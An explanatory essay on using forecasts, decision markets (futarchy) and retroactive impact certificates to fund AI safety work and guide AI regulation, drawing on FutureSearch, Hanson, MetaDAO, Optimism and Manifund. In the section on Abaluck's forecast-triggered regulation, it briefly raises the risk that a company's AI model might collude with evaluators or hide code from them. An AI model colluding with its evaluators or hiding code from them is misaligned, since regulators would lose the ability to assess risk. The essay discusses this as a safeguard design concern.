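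The gain also depends on the target FutureSearch chose. Its forecaster estimated that ControlAI already had between 120 and 130 qualifying signatures. If the target had been 135, the group would very likely have reached it without the donation, and if it had been 1,000, the group would very likely have fallen short even with the donation. In both cases the gain would have been close to zero, although the money would have bought the same number of extra signatures.

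The size of the requests also distorts the comparison. The first $250,000 would raise ControlAI's chance from 39% to 54%, or 6 points per $100,000, while the remaining $750,000 would add only about 2 points per $100,000. GPAI Policy Lab's rate falls from 2 points per $100,000 to 0.5 after its first $250,000. A small request covers only early spending, which tends to achieve the most, so a donor with $50,000 to give should compare what each project would do with that amount.

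Even a perfect forecast of uptake could mislead a funder, because the "hidden failures" described earlier have users and citations but do no good. The forecasts also give little weight to problems that would not stop a project from reaching its target, and FutureSearch advises donors to investigate further before they give.

FutureSearch also ran a general-purpose AI agent, Claude Code, on three of the proposals with the same instructions. The two systems gave Transluce similar chances with no donation (25% from Claude and 21% from FutureSearch's tool), but differed widely on ControlAI (55% and 39%) and GPAI Policy Lab (28% and 11%). Claude used ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which FutureSearch's tool had checked and lowered. For GPAI Policy Lab, Claude found evidence that the tool had missed, including the fact that European enforcement of rules on general-purpose AI had just begun.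 The 17-point gap on GPAI Policy Lab is at least as large as the estimated gain for 12 of the 18 proposals. An error in the no-donation forecast cancels out of the estimated gain only if it affects the with-donation forecast equally.

None of these questions will resolve before the end of 2028 unless a project reaches its target early. FutureSearch bases its confidence on its tool's record on thousands of other questions, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Resolution will not show the gain from a donation, because each project's outcome will be seen only with the donation or only without it. With many more proposals, a funder could test the average gain, though not the gain for any one project, by picking at random which ones to support and comparing the success rates of the two groups.

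### How funders' own predictions have turned out

Some large funders have forecast the results of their own grants for years, which gives better evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. At Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed 2,850 of these predictions, in fields including animal welfare and vaccine trials, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false.

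The practice is meant as substitute feedback. Prieto quotes an internal document in which his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reasoned that a funder might never learn whether its grant caused a success, but could at least check whether the events it predicted happened about as often as it expected. Using numbers also removes ambiguity, since a colleague who calls a milestone "likely" could mean 55% or 90%.

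A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. By that standard the staff did fairly well. Their predictions came true 66% of the time when they were 60% to 70% confident, and 83% of the time when they were 80% to 90% confident. Only five of the eight predictions above 90% came true, which suggests overconfidence, though eight is a small sample.

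Good calibration does not require much knowledge of individual grants. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because about half of the predicted events happened, and would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The staff's average was 0.217. The score can be split into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of events that happened, so the last term is about 0.25. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. It was 0.037, compared with 0.25 for perfect foresight. The remaining term, miscalibration, was only about 0.004. The staff were roughly calibrated but had limited ability to tell which predictions would come true. Muehlhauser thinks this is because people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, whereas discrimination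 takes research, and staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes.

The record is also less independent than that of a public tournament. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have interpreted a vague one generously. Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, staff had not yet scored 487, in many cases because they were waiting to decide whether to renew the grant. They had set aside another 115 as too vague, too laborious to check or dependent on something that never happened. Some predictions were about the funder's own opinions, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant.

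GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports similar results for a charity evaluator that mostly funds global health. Of 660 forecasts its researchers made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had resolved. On average, the probabilities they gave were slightly too high for events they thought likely and slightly too low for events they thought unlikely. Some forecasts were about the results of GiveWell's own analyses, which its researchers had not finished by the deadline.

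GiveWell can also go back to a health programme and count the children it reached, which gives it feedback that AI safety funders mostly lack. In one such review, it found that a programme had been about twice as cost-effective as first estimated and had saved around 8,000 lives.

Both funders also forecast whether a grantee will reach a milestone if the grant goes ahead, but they usually don't record a second forecast for the case where it doesn't. Without that second forecast, they can't estimate how much the grant changes the chance of success. A funder could be perfectly calibrated on such milestones while supporting only projects that would have succeeded anyway.

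### Putting a value on success

FutureSearch's comparison also lacks a figure for how much each success would be worth. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, tried to produce this kind of figure in a pilot with Metaculus in late 2023, which Wu describes in *Predicting Progress*. Nineteen scientists each reviewed one of five life-science proposals and were told to imagine that it would receive $50 million over five years. For each of two milestones, they forecast the chance of success and the scores that a panel in 2032 would give its scientific and social impact.

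The impact scale runs from 1 to 10, and each step doubles the value, so a score of 8 is worth eight times as much as a score of 5. Wu chose this scale because a few projects account for much of the progress in science, and ordinary review scores bunch near the top and penalise risky ideas. To combine the answers, she converts each score s into a value of 2ˢ, averages the scientific and social values, and weights the result by the chance of success. When the second milestone builds on the first, the formula is

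expected value = P(first) × value of first + P(second) × (value of second − value of first)

For one proposal, reviewers gave the first milestone an 80% chance and scores that work out to a value of about 195. They gave the second a 41% chance and a value of about 301, which is 106 more than the first. The proposal's expected value is therefore 0.80 × 195 + 0.41 × 106, or about 200. Unlike FutureSearch's percentage points, this number is in principle comparable across proposals, because every reviewer uses the same scale.

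The scale only works if reviewers mean the same thing by a given score. As a reference point, the federation told them how a small group of scientists had rated an average US government research grant. Reviewers still found social impact hard to interpret. Some said their probabilities felt like guesses, partly because the proposals were only a few pages long. But about two-thirds of reviewers liked the process or thought it worth developing.

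They also noticed that applicants could meet some milestones on a technicality. A loophole makes a milestone easier to meet but less valuable, and applicants who write their own milestones have a reason to leave them vague. Wu therefore recommends that funders or reviewers write the milestones. The same concern applies to any funder who pays for a shift in a forecast, since applicants will learn to propose outcomes that money can easily change.

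The pilot had no comparison group and awarded no money, so it shows that scientists can complete such a review but not that the review selects better projects. Its reviewers also forecast how likely projects were to succeed with funding but not without it, so the federation had no estimate of the difference a grant would make. FutureSearch estimated that difference but lacked the federation's common scale of value. A funder ranking AI safety grants would need both the estimate and the scale, and a panel able to judge by 2032 how much a piece of safety work had mattered.

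### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

A regulator could act whenever the forecast probability of harm gets too high, without ranking anything. The economist Jason Abaluck proposes such a rule in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Existing proposals often require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that the measured abilities may be poor guides to danger, or that the tests may detect a problem only after missing a more dangerous change.

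Under his plan, a government agency or its contractor would use leading AI models to build several forecasting systems, called evaluators. The evaluators would have read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If the probability crossed a threshold, the company would have to pause development of its most advanced models while people audited them. It could start again once the forecast chance of disaster if work resumed had fallen for a fixed period.

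Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. One of his examples assumes that OpenAI releases a future model by a certain date without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome to be forecast is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. Most of these terms are easy to check, but someone would have to decide after the disaster whether access to the model had been a substantial cause.

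Before regulators relied on the evaluators, Abaluck would test them on events that happen more often, such as model releases, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. He would compare them with prediction markets and superforecasters, who he says still outperform the best models when both have similar information. Until the models catch up, superforecasters would add less frequent forecasts. These tests could show whether inside access improves a forecast. They would be weak evidence of how accurately an evaluator forecasts catastrophes, because one with an excellent record on release dates could still estimate the risk of a disaster at 0.5% when it was 2%.

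The companies and their models would also have reasons to hide information. Abaluck suggests audits and heavy penalties for concealment. He also suggests using a mix of evaluators and not telling the companies which ones, to make it harder for a company's model to collude with them. He accepts that regulators probably cannot stop every attempt by a model to hide code from the evaluators. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities and explanations, with the explanations going only to regulators.

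He does not set a threshold. He thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but that even a modest risk could justify a pause. Regulators would also need a rule for combining several risks, and he suggests they might use the largest. That could greatly understate the total risk. If five independent disasters each had a 3% chance, the rule would give 3%, although the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14%.

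Abaluck's evaluators would not normally estimate the benefit of a particular safeguard. He agrees that regulators would ideally know how much each possible remedy would change the risk, as in the biological study, but expects the effect to depend heavily on the remedy's details. His forecasts are meant to show that some action is needed, and regulators would still have to work out which.

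## The case for letting markets choose policies

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes futarchy, a system in which traders rather than regulators would choose between policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee the agencies that calculate it. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on how high the measure would be with the policy and without it. If prices clearly indicated higher welfare with the policy, it would become law.

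Hanson calls the measure GDP+, meaning an improved version of gross domestic product. Its simplest form averages the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness.

### From opening price to settlement

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill, and the official welfare figure for 2030 will be between 0 and 1. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays this figure in dollars, so a result of 0.67 pays 67 cents. Trades in one market count only if the bill passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails. Both markets open at 60 cents, which means traders expect the bill to make no difference to the figure.

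Maria thinks the bill would raise the figure to 0.66. She deposits $620 and receives 620 "dollars if it passes" and 620 "dollars if it fails". The exchange takes no risk, because exactly one of the two sets will become real money. She spends her "dollars if it passes" on 1,000 contracts at an average of 62 cents, which raises the price in that market to 64 cents. The price in the other market stays at 60 cents.

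Hanson requires a clear gap between the two markets' prices before a policy becomes law. In one version of his rule, the gap must average at least twice the bid–ask spread (the difference between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers) in each of two consecutive weeks. If the spread is 1 cent and the 4-cent gap lasts, the bill passes, and the exchange cancels every trade in the market conditional on the bill failing. In 2030 the agencies announce a figure of 0.67, and Maria collects $670, a profit of $50 at the expense of the people who sold to her. If they had announced 0.58, she would have lost $40. If the bill had failed, her 620 "dollars if it fails" would have become real dollars, returning her whole deposit.

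Because of this refund, Maria can ignore the chance that the bill fails and think only about what would happen if it passed. The two prices are conditional forecasts, E[W|N] for welfare under the new policy and E[W|Q] for welfare under the status quo. The bill becomes law when the first is clearly higher. The gap between them measures the bill's effect only if the bill's passing does not also reveal something else about the country.

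### Why Hanson trusts traders

Hanson thinks that democracies adopt many bad policies because they fail to use information that somebody already has. Economists have long criticised tariffs, but trade policy is often closer to public opinion than to their advice. Voters have little reason to study such questions because one vote rarely changes the outcome. Traders have more reason, since they can make money by studying them and lose money when they trade on mistaken beliefs. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson writes that people who overrate their own expertise eventually lose their money and stop taking part.

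A market can also collect knowledge that people would not volunteer in a meeting. Hanson imagines a company that uses a pair of markets in its own shares to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. A junior employee who knows the boss is doing badly could trade anonymously, without fear of retaliation, and would profit if the company dismissed the boss and then prospered.

He supports this by comparing markets with other sources of forecasts. Betting markets were closer than major polls to US presidential election results in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, employee markets beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. The average trader in election markets was biased towards a favourite candidate, but prices depended more on a group of experienced traders who invested twice as much and made a sixth as many errors. In laboratory experiments,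 markets gathered information well even when four people traded $4 over four minutes.

All of these markets forecast events that would resolve fairly soon, and none was used to choose a policy. Hanson also acknowledged that no study had compared markets with academic-style institutions, which are the main alternative source of advice on a subject like AI. He presented futarchy as an engineering idea that deserves small tests, first in laboratories, then in companies and government agencies, and only much later in a national government.

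### Manipulators as a source of profit

A company that would benefit from a bill might buy contracts just to raise the price. Hanson replies that the company would lose money to better-informed traders. If it pushes the price to 70 cents and other traders still expect the contract to pay 60 cents, they can expect to gain 10 cents on each contract they sell to it. These potential gains attract more people to study the bill, so the price could end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulation. Traders who do not know how much a manipulator wants to move the price will sometimes correct for it too little and sometimes too much. Hanson concludes that manipulators can add noise to a price but cannot bias it on average, provided that other traders expect manipulation and have enough money to bet against it.

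The refunds weaken this argument. If traders push the price back down and the bill fails, the exchange cancels their sales and refunds the company, so the traders earn nothing for having stopped the bill. They profit only if the bill passes anyway, or if the company has also pushed down the price in the other market, where trades stand if the bill fails.

The experiments Hanson cites support him. In one that he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders had a financial incentive to push the price up. The others adjusted the prices they would trade at, and the market remained about as accurate as before. In a follow-up, some traders stood to gain by misleading observers who had to estimate an asset's value from its price, but the observers' estimates were no worse. The economist Colin Camerer tried manipulation at real racetracks by placing large bets and cancelling them before the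 race, and other bettors mostly did not follow him. However, a later laboratory experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found that determined, well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on those prices. The defence therefore depends on Hanson's condition that honest traders can outspend the manipulator.

### MetaDAO and the price of a token

The first large trial began in November 2023 on MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These groups hold a shared fund in cryptocurrency and make decisions through software. Each measures success by the price of its own token, which works much like a company share.

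Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains the process with example prices. A token that normally trades at $1,000 trades at $1,100 in a market whose trades count only if a proposal passes, and at $900 in a market whose trades count only if it fails. Traders therefore expect the token to be worth $200 more if the proposal passes. After three days the software compares the average prices, and the proposal passes if the "pass" average is at least 3% higher. Traders in the market that counts keep whatever they bought, so nobody has to announce an official result. One weakness is that the average gives the quiet first hours as much weight as the busy final ones, so someone could gain a lasting advantage by trading heavily at the start.

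The proposals have mostly been about products and money. Traders rejected a plan for MetaDAO to build Futard.io, a site for launching joke cryptocurrencies. They also turned down a $6 million sale of tokens to venture capital investors. Critics thought the discount was too large, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. In October 2025 traders approved a different sale, which Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says raised $10 million.

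Participation in MetaDAO's markets has varied widely. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* quotes a founder who recalled about 50 people trading on each of the first proposals. By March 2025, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, nine organisations had used MetaDAO for 62 decisions. From May 2024 onwards, traders had made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, or roughly $54,000 per decision. One organisation, Sanctum, drew 1,648 participants over four decisions, although some may have been hoping for free tokens. Pine Analytics puts total trading on proposals at $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth.

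People have also tried to manipulate MetaDAO's markets. Ben Hawkins, who wanted to buy many tokens from MetaDAO's fund, spent about $250,000 trying to pass an early proposal and failed. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* describes a later attempt to take $1.57 million from Umbra, a project launched on the platform. The attacker used about $135,000 to push the "pass" price up and the "fail" price down. Other traders bought the cheap "fail" tokens and sold the expensive "pass" ones, and the proposal failed with "pass" trading 17% below "fail". Because the attacker had distorted both prices, traders who bought "fail" tokens could profit even though the proposal was rejected.

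This response fits Hanson's argument, but the defence was fairly narrow. Traders exchanged only about $358,000 in total, and a single $86,000 sale started the eight-minute run of trades that brought the "pass" price back below "fail". Some attacks may be harder to stop. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that a proposer can sometimes raise the "pass" price without creating matching value, so human reviewers still need to screen proposals.

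Nobody can observe what a token would have been worth under the rejected option, so it is hard to tell whether MetaDAO's markets chose well. The platform's income does not settle the question either, because it came from trading fees, which depend heavily on cryptocurrency market sentiment and on how many new tokens launch. That income reached $2.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that it then fell by almost 80% in one quarter.

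### Optimism's comparison with a committee

A 2025 trial compared a decision market directly with a committee. Optimism, which runs a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, wanted to give grants to projects that would attract more deposits to those chains. It let a decision market and its usual Grants Council each choose five projects from the same list of 22. Each winner would receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The trial measured success by the increase in the dollar value of each project's deposits over the 84 days to June 12, 2025.

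Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Most of the forecasters were new to Optimism's decision-making and started with 50 play tokens. Accurate forecasters could win real OP tokens, but nobody could lose money.

The market and the council agreed on two projects, Rocket Pool and SuperForm. Deposits in the market's five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the market ranked third and the council ranked sixth, one point short of fifth place. The market picked the two best performers among the projects either side chose, but also the worst one.

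The market's forecasts of the amounts were poor. According to a commenter on the findings, traders expected the five projects to gain about $239 million in total, but the projects gained about $31 million. The average error was therefore around $40 million per project, while the forecasts for the projects in fifth and tenth place were less than $4 million apart. An equal error for every project would not have changed the ranking, but even small differences between the errors could have changed which projects got a grant. The market's favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million and gained nothing. Its work was meant to spread a token that people deposit in other projects, and the official measure did not count those deposits.

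Optimism concluded that the market had probably chosen at least as well as the council, but warned against reading much into three differing choices. Butter, the company that ran the market, was far more enthusiastic in *InfoFi Domain*, reporting a gain of $61.50 in deposits for each OP token the market awarded, against $0.28 for the council, "a 219x improvement". The ratio is so large mainly because the council's total gain was close to zero, at only $140,000 for 500,000 tokens, so a single successful project would have changed the ratio greatly.

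The comparison may also have been unfair to the council. One member complained that they had received little more than a list of names instead of the detailed plans they normally study, and suggested random selection as a better benchmark. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to run its usual process.

The trial also left out half of Hanson's method. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow *if it received a grant*, and the projects with the highest estimates were funded. Hanson's rule would compare each estimate with the project's expected growth without a grant. Without forecasts like FutureSearch's no-donation ones, grants could go to projects that would have grown anyway. In its follow-up *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, Optimism tried to isolate the grants' effect by comparing projects on either side of the funding cut-off, but 22 projects allow few such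 comparisons.

### Tests in government, business and AI safety

The US government nearly tested conditional markets on foreign policy. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, showed how traders could estimate the chance of war if the United States moved troops and if it did not. He helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have produced such estimates for the Middle East. The project was cancelled in July 2003 after critics called it "Terrorism Futures", so no one found out whether its prices would have been useful.

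Other markets have been purely advisory. In 1996, traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets could bet on how the parties would do under different nominees. Prices always implied that some other Republican would do better against Bill Clinton than Bob Dole, but the party nominated Dole anyway. Hewlett-Packard's markets only forecast sales. Companies have been slow to go further, and *Where are all the decision markets* suggests this is partly because traders find conditional contracts confusing.

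The trial closest to AI safety came from Geodesic, a new AI safety company. In September 2025, it announced in *AI Safety Research Futarchy* that it would use conditional markets to decide which projects to supervise in a training programme for alignment researchers. The mentors could trade too, as Hanson recommends for insiders. Geodesic hoped that a similar system could later help choose research agendas and grants. Small trainee projects are a good place to test the mechanics because mistakes do little harm and results arrive quickly. But the trial would not show whether traders can judge a law meant to prevent a catastrophe decades away.

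### What a market on an AI law would need

None of the decisions in these trials concerned an AI law or a pause in AI development. FRI's forecasts about a law on testing AI systems came from a survey that was not used to make any decision.

Suppose a legislature opened a decision market on a bill requiring outside experts to test new AI models before release. The contract would have to specify which version of the bill counts and when it must pass. It would also need a measure of success that supporters and opponents both accept, a payment date that traders are willing to wait for, and a body that both sides trust to announce the result. Even then, the market would work only if informed people could trade legally and in large enough amounts.

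Bets on extinction cannot pay out, so the markets might bet on a smaller disaster instead, but the bill's effect could then be too small to show up in the prices. If the bill cut the chance of an AI incident killing a million people by 2030 from 1% to 0.8%, it would save 2,000 lives on average. But the price of a contract paying $1 if the incident happened would differ by only 0.2 cents between the two markets. With a spread of 1 cent, Hanson's rule would require a gap of 2 cents, so the bill would not pass.

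Hanson discusses the same difficulty with small decisions, such as whether to build a stadium. He suggests that traders first approve a general rule for all stadiums. Under that rule, later markets would use a narrower measure, such as the region's welfare. For AI, the narrower measure might be the number of serious incidents each year. But companies that test their models more would probably find and report more incidents, so a useful bill could look harmful. Hanson would not let markets approve policies that substantially change how welfare is measured. Applied strictly, this restriction could exclude many bills on AI testing and reporting.

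### Choosing what to measure

The measure is the most important part of the design, because traders will support whatever raises it, whether or not anyone benefits. Hanson mentions the story of a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and produced a few enormous ones. AI safety work is especially hard to fit to one measure. FutureSearch used a broad test, whether outsiders used a project's work, but even that did not suit every proposal. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains that the company left out community spaces and efforts to raise public awareness. In *Futarchy, Today*, a 2024 presentation for Butter, Hajjar listed "who defines objectives?" among the open research questions.

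Hanson answers that representatives can improve the measure gradually. They would start with GDP and debate each amendment by comparing the policies that would follow from the old and new definitions in real or imagined cases, then keep the definition whose mistakes seemed easier to tolerate. He would include things that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of cities, by taking the middle rating from several independent commissions. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect everything else, but Hanson argues that traders only predict the result and can tolerate a noisy measure, so it is better to measure something important badly than to leave it out.

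To guard against mistakes in the definition of welfare, he also proposes a second market that would forecast welfare as representatives will define it a year later. It could veto a policy that looked good only under today's definition, which would help if people noticed the mistake within a year. Hanson points out that any government guided by crude statistics runs similar risks. But officials who see an absurd recommendation can ignore it, whereas under futarchy it would become law unless the veto or a court stopped it.

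Other versions rely more on later judgment. Peter McCluskey suggested to Hanson that private groups could propose formulas for welfare, and traders could bet on which would best match the choices of a jury or legislature in a random sample of imagined cases. The law professor Michael Abramowicz prefers what he calls predictocracy, in which markets would forecast whether people will later approve of a decision, as Hanson explains in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*. Evaluating an AI bill this way would require later judges who could tell whether the bill had helped, rather than a formula for safety.

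The weight given to future years also matters. If each year counted 3% less than the one before, a harm in 2100 would count about a ninth as much as the same harm in 2026. Representatives who cared more about the distant future could choose a lower rate. A total that covers all future years would never be final, so Hanson suggests combining this year's welfare with the total that officials will announce next year, which will itself include their view of later years.

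To account for extinction, he suggests that officials estimate afterwards how likely the country's destruction had been, and reduce the welfare figure accordingly. Suppose that without the AI bill, welfare would be 0.70 before this adjustment, and a panel would later judge that there had been a 5% chance of extinction. Counting extinction as zero, adjusted welfare would be 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. With the bill, the country might be slightly poorer, at 0.69, but the panel would put the past risk at only 2%, giving 0.98 × 0.69 = 0.676. The market would favour the bill by about 1 cent.

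Bets on extinction risk could then pay out while everyone was still alive. But the bill wins in this example only because of the panel's estimates, and surviving until 2030 would hardly test them. Traders would make money by predicting what the panel would say, even if they thought the panel was wrong.

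## The case for paying later, once results can be judged

Hanson's panel would look back at a danger and estimate how large it had been, so that an exchange could settle bets on a policy. Funders can use hindsight more directly by paying for a project after seeing what it achieved, which is usually called retroactive funding. It works like a prize, except that the funder need not describe the winning work in advance. Most projects need money before they have results, so some versions have investors pay at the start in exchange for a share of the later payment.

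### From a finished project to a price

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in *Certificates of impact* in 2014. Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it with a public statement, such as a line at the bottom of a blog post. The certificate is a claim to the credit, and its owner can sell all or part of it. Teams and their donors would first have to agree on how much credit each deserves. Christiano welcomed this because it would make people state openly who had caused what.

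Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* adds investors. Founders sell shares in a project they have not started, and profit-seeking investors buy the shares they expect to rise in value. If the project succeeds, a foundation or wealthy donor, whom Alexander calls the "final oracular funder", buys the shares from the investors. Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes how this works on Manifund, the charity funding website that has run most of the trials. A founder sets a minimum budget and investors bid in an auction. If the bids reach the minimum, the highest bidders get shares and the founder gets the money. Otherwise, the project gets nothing.

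Suppose investors think a project has a 20% chance of success, and that a funder will pay $100,000 for the project's certificate in three years if it succeeds. The certificate's expected payout is 0.20 × $100,000 = $20,000. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay at most $20,000 ÷ 1.1³, or about $15,000, for it today. A cautious investor would pay less because of the 80% chance of losing the whole investment.

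The early price is therefore a forecast of the later judgment, though it is harder to interpret than the price of a prediction market contract. A price of $20,000 could mean a 20% chance of a $100,000 purchase or a 40% chance of a $50,000 one. The price also depends on whether investors expect the funder to be able to pay. If they thought there was only an even chance that the funder would still have money in three years, the price would halve even if the project hadn't changed.

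Paying later does not make good work cheaper. A funder who pays $100,000 for the one project in five that succeeds spends an average of $20,000 per project. The founder received only $15,000 of that, and the other $5,000 is the investors' return. Advocates think investors earn this return by taking the losses on failed projects and by finding good ones that a large foundation would overlook. Someone who knows a founder well might estimate a 40% chance of success when the foundation estimates 20%. Resale also makes buying less of a commitment, since a donor who spots a bargain can later sell it to a better-suited owner.

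Their main argument is that results are easier to judge than to predict. Christiano wrote that predictions about charitable projects are expensive and inaccurate, and often beyond the means of small donors. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, said that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful."

### The first purchases

Christiano and Katja Grace tried the idea in 2015 with the Impact Purchase, which they announced in *$10k of experimental EA funding*. They bought certificates only for finished work. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015) they defended this choice but accepted that many projects cannot begin until a large funder predicts that they will do well. They suggested that people could start small and expand after each success, or pay the first costs themselves.

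Eight people applied to the first round, with work ranging from research to party planning. According to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the organisers paid $600 for half of a blog post about donation matching and $400 for 3% of the work of organising a series of parties for readers of a Harry Potter fan novel. At these prices, the whole post was worth $1,200 and the whole party effort about $13,300. The organisers stressed that their evaluations were rough. *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015) explains that they priced projects partly by estimating how much each had increased donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

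Two rounds later, another buyer bought 9.9% of the parties at a valuation of about $10,000 (*Impact purchase round 3*). As part of that deal, the organisers sold some of their share for roughly a quarter less than they had paid for it. By December they had spent half of the $10,000 they had set aside for purchases. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) asked sellers for only a one-sentence description and a price, to save everyone time. No outside investors had paid for the work in advance, so the trial tested whether people could price past work, but not whether early buyers could predict those prices.

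### Investors on Manifund

Alexander and Manifund ran a funding round with investors in 2023. They promised to share at least $20,000 among forecasting projects after about six months, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. According to Alexander's *Impact market mini grants results*, five judges then valued each project, and the organisers used the median valuation.

The investors had valued the projects at about $45,000 in total, but the judges' medians came to only $21,125, so the investors' prices forecast more than twice the judged value overall. At the judges' values, only one project made a profit. One investor had bought all of Max Morawski's plan to teach rationality workshops at the University of Maryland for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The organisers then decided that two other projects deserved more than the judges had given them and raised their total offer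 to $31,125, so three projects made money in the end.

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Investors had put the most money, $8,000, into subsidies for betting markets that the judges did not especially want. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that displays forecasts as news, and its founder built it with his own money. He had valued it at $20,000 and the judges thought it was worth $6,000, so investors had been right to stay away, but an ordinary grant could have covered his costs.

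The judges also disagreed widely about an unfinished project. Devansh Mehta was building a market for investigative journalism in India using hypercerts, which are impact certificates recorded on a blockchain. One judge recommended paying $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000. Alexander felt that the round had failed Mehta, because the judges had to guess how the project would turn out, and certificates were supposed to make such guesses unnecessary. Alexander offered him a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 after the project had finished.

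Others have since used hypercerts mainly for environmental work. Hypercerts' *Announcements* (2025) describes a round in which people who look after natural areas issued "Ecocerts" and received donations plus matching funds. This arrangement is closer to crowdfunding than to a market with investors.

A second Manifund round, in 2024, began with the projects that Alexander had turned down for ordinary grants. *Manifund Q1 Retro* (2024) reports that he gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and that 12 of the rest then raised about $50,000 from investors. Five funders agreed to consider buying the results in 2025, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, which support AI safety work. They would value each finished project as if it were a new proposal certain to succeed.

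Investors were so scarce that Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and a donor later added $5,000 for one of them, bringing the total to about $17,000. The volunteers could give any profit to charity but had none of their own money at stake, so for a large part of this round the investors did not carry the risk.

A smaller fund for projects related to the prediction market site Manifold paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The best of them had attracted no investment, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. Traders could not bet against a project unless they already owned shares in it, which probably helped keep prices too high. The judges found the monthly evaluations tedious, and the last one was a month late. After all these rounds, Manifund still had not found a case where certificates had led to better funding decisions.

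Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* (2026) concedes that small tests are not worth the complication, and it does not report any payments from the 2024 round. The post still calls impact markets the best way known to coordinate charity on a large scale. It suggests that, in the meantime, founders set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares in these companies, and large funders could pay them for good work.

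### Optimism's votes on past work

The largest trial was well funded but had no investors. Optimism, the blockchain organisation that compared a decision market with its Grants Council, ran it as a separate programme that paid for software and other work that had already benefited its network. Selected community members, called badgeholders, divided the money. According to *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, 24 of them divided $1 million in the first round and 74 divided 10 million of Optimism's OP tokens in the second.

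The third round was much bigger, with 501 recipients, up from 195, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 Learnings & Reflections*. Voters had to assess more than 600 projects, and a project needed at least 17 votes to receive anything. Carl Cervone's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (2024) reports that voters felt overwhelmed and struggled to tell weak projects from good ones that few people had heard of. It also reports that projects close to the threshold campaigned for votes.

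In the fourth round, voters chose how to weight various measures of blockchain activity, and a formula divided 10 million OP among 230 projects. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that the top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money. Voters found weighting measures much easier, but the measures missed things like quality and momentum.

The fifth round went back to voting on projects and gave 8 million OP to 79 of them. Each voter assessed only 20 to 30 projects, and the organisers separated experts from non-experts. The two groups chose quite differently, and Cervone recalled that about 80% of the voters surveyed afterwards preferred the experts' choices. Voters tended to give every project a little. A small project typically received 1–2% of the money in its category and a large one 3–5%, so a team could have gained by splitting a large project into five small ones.

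Cervone concluded that people are good at saying which of two projects was more valuable, but bad at saying how much more. This is a problem for impact certificates, because their prices depend on how much value a project created. After five rounds, he also had no data showing that retroactive funding led to better outcomes. Optimism's voters did not find it easy to agree about the past, though Buterin may be right that it is easier than agreeing about the future.

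### Budgets for early AI safety funders

Certificates have hardly been tried on AI safety. Before the 2024 rounds, Manifund offered them for entries to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews essay contest. Manifund lists 12 projects for the contest, but none of them won.

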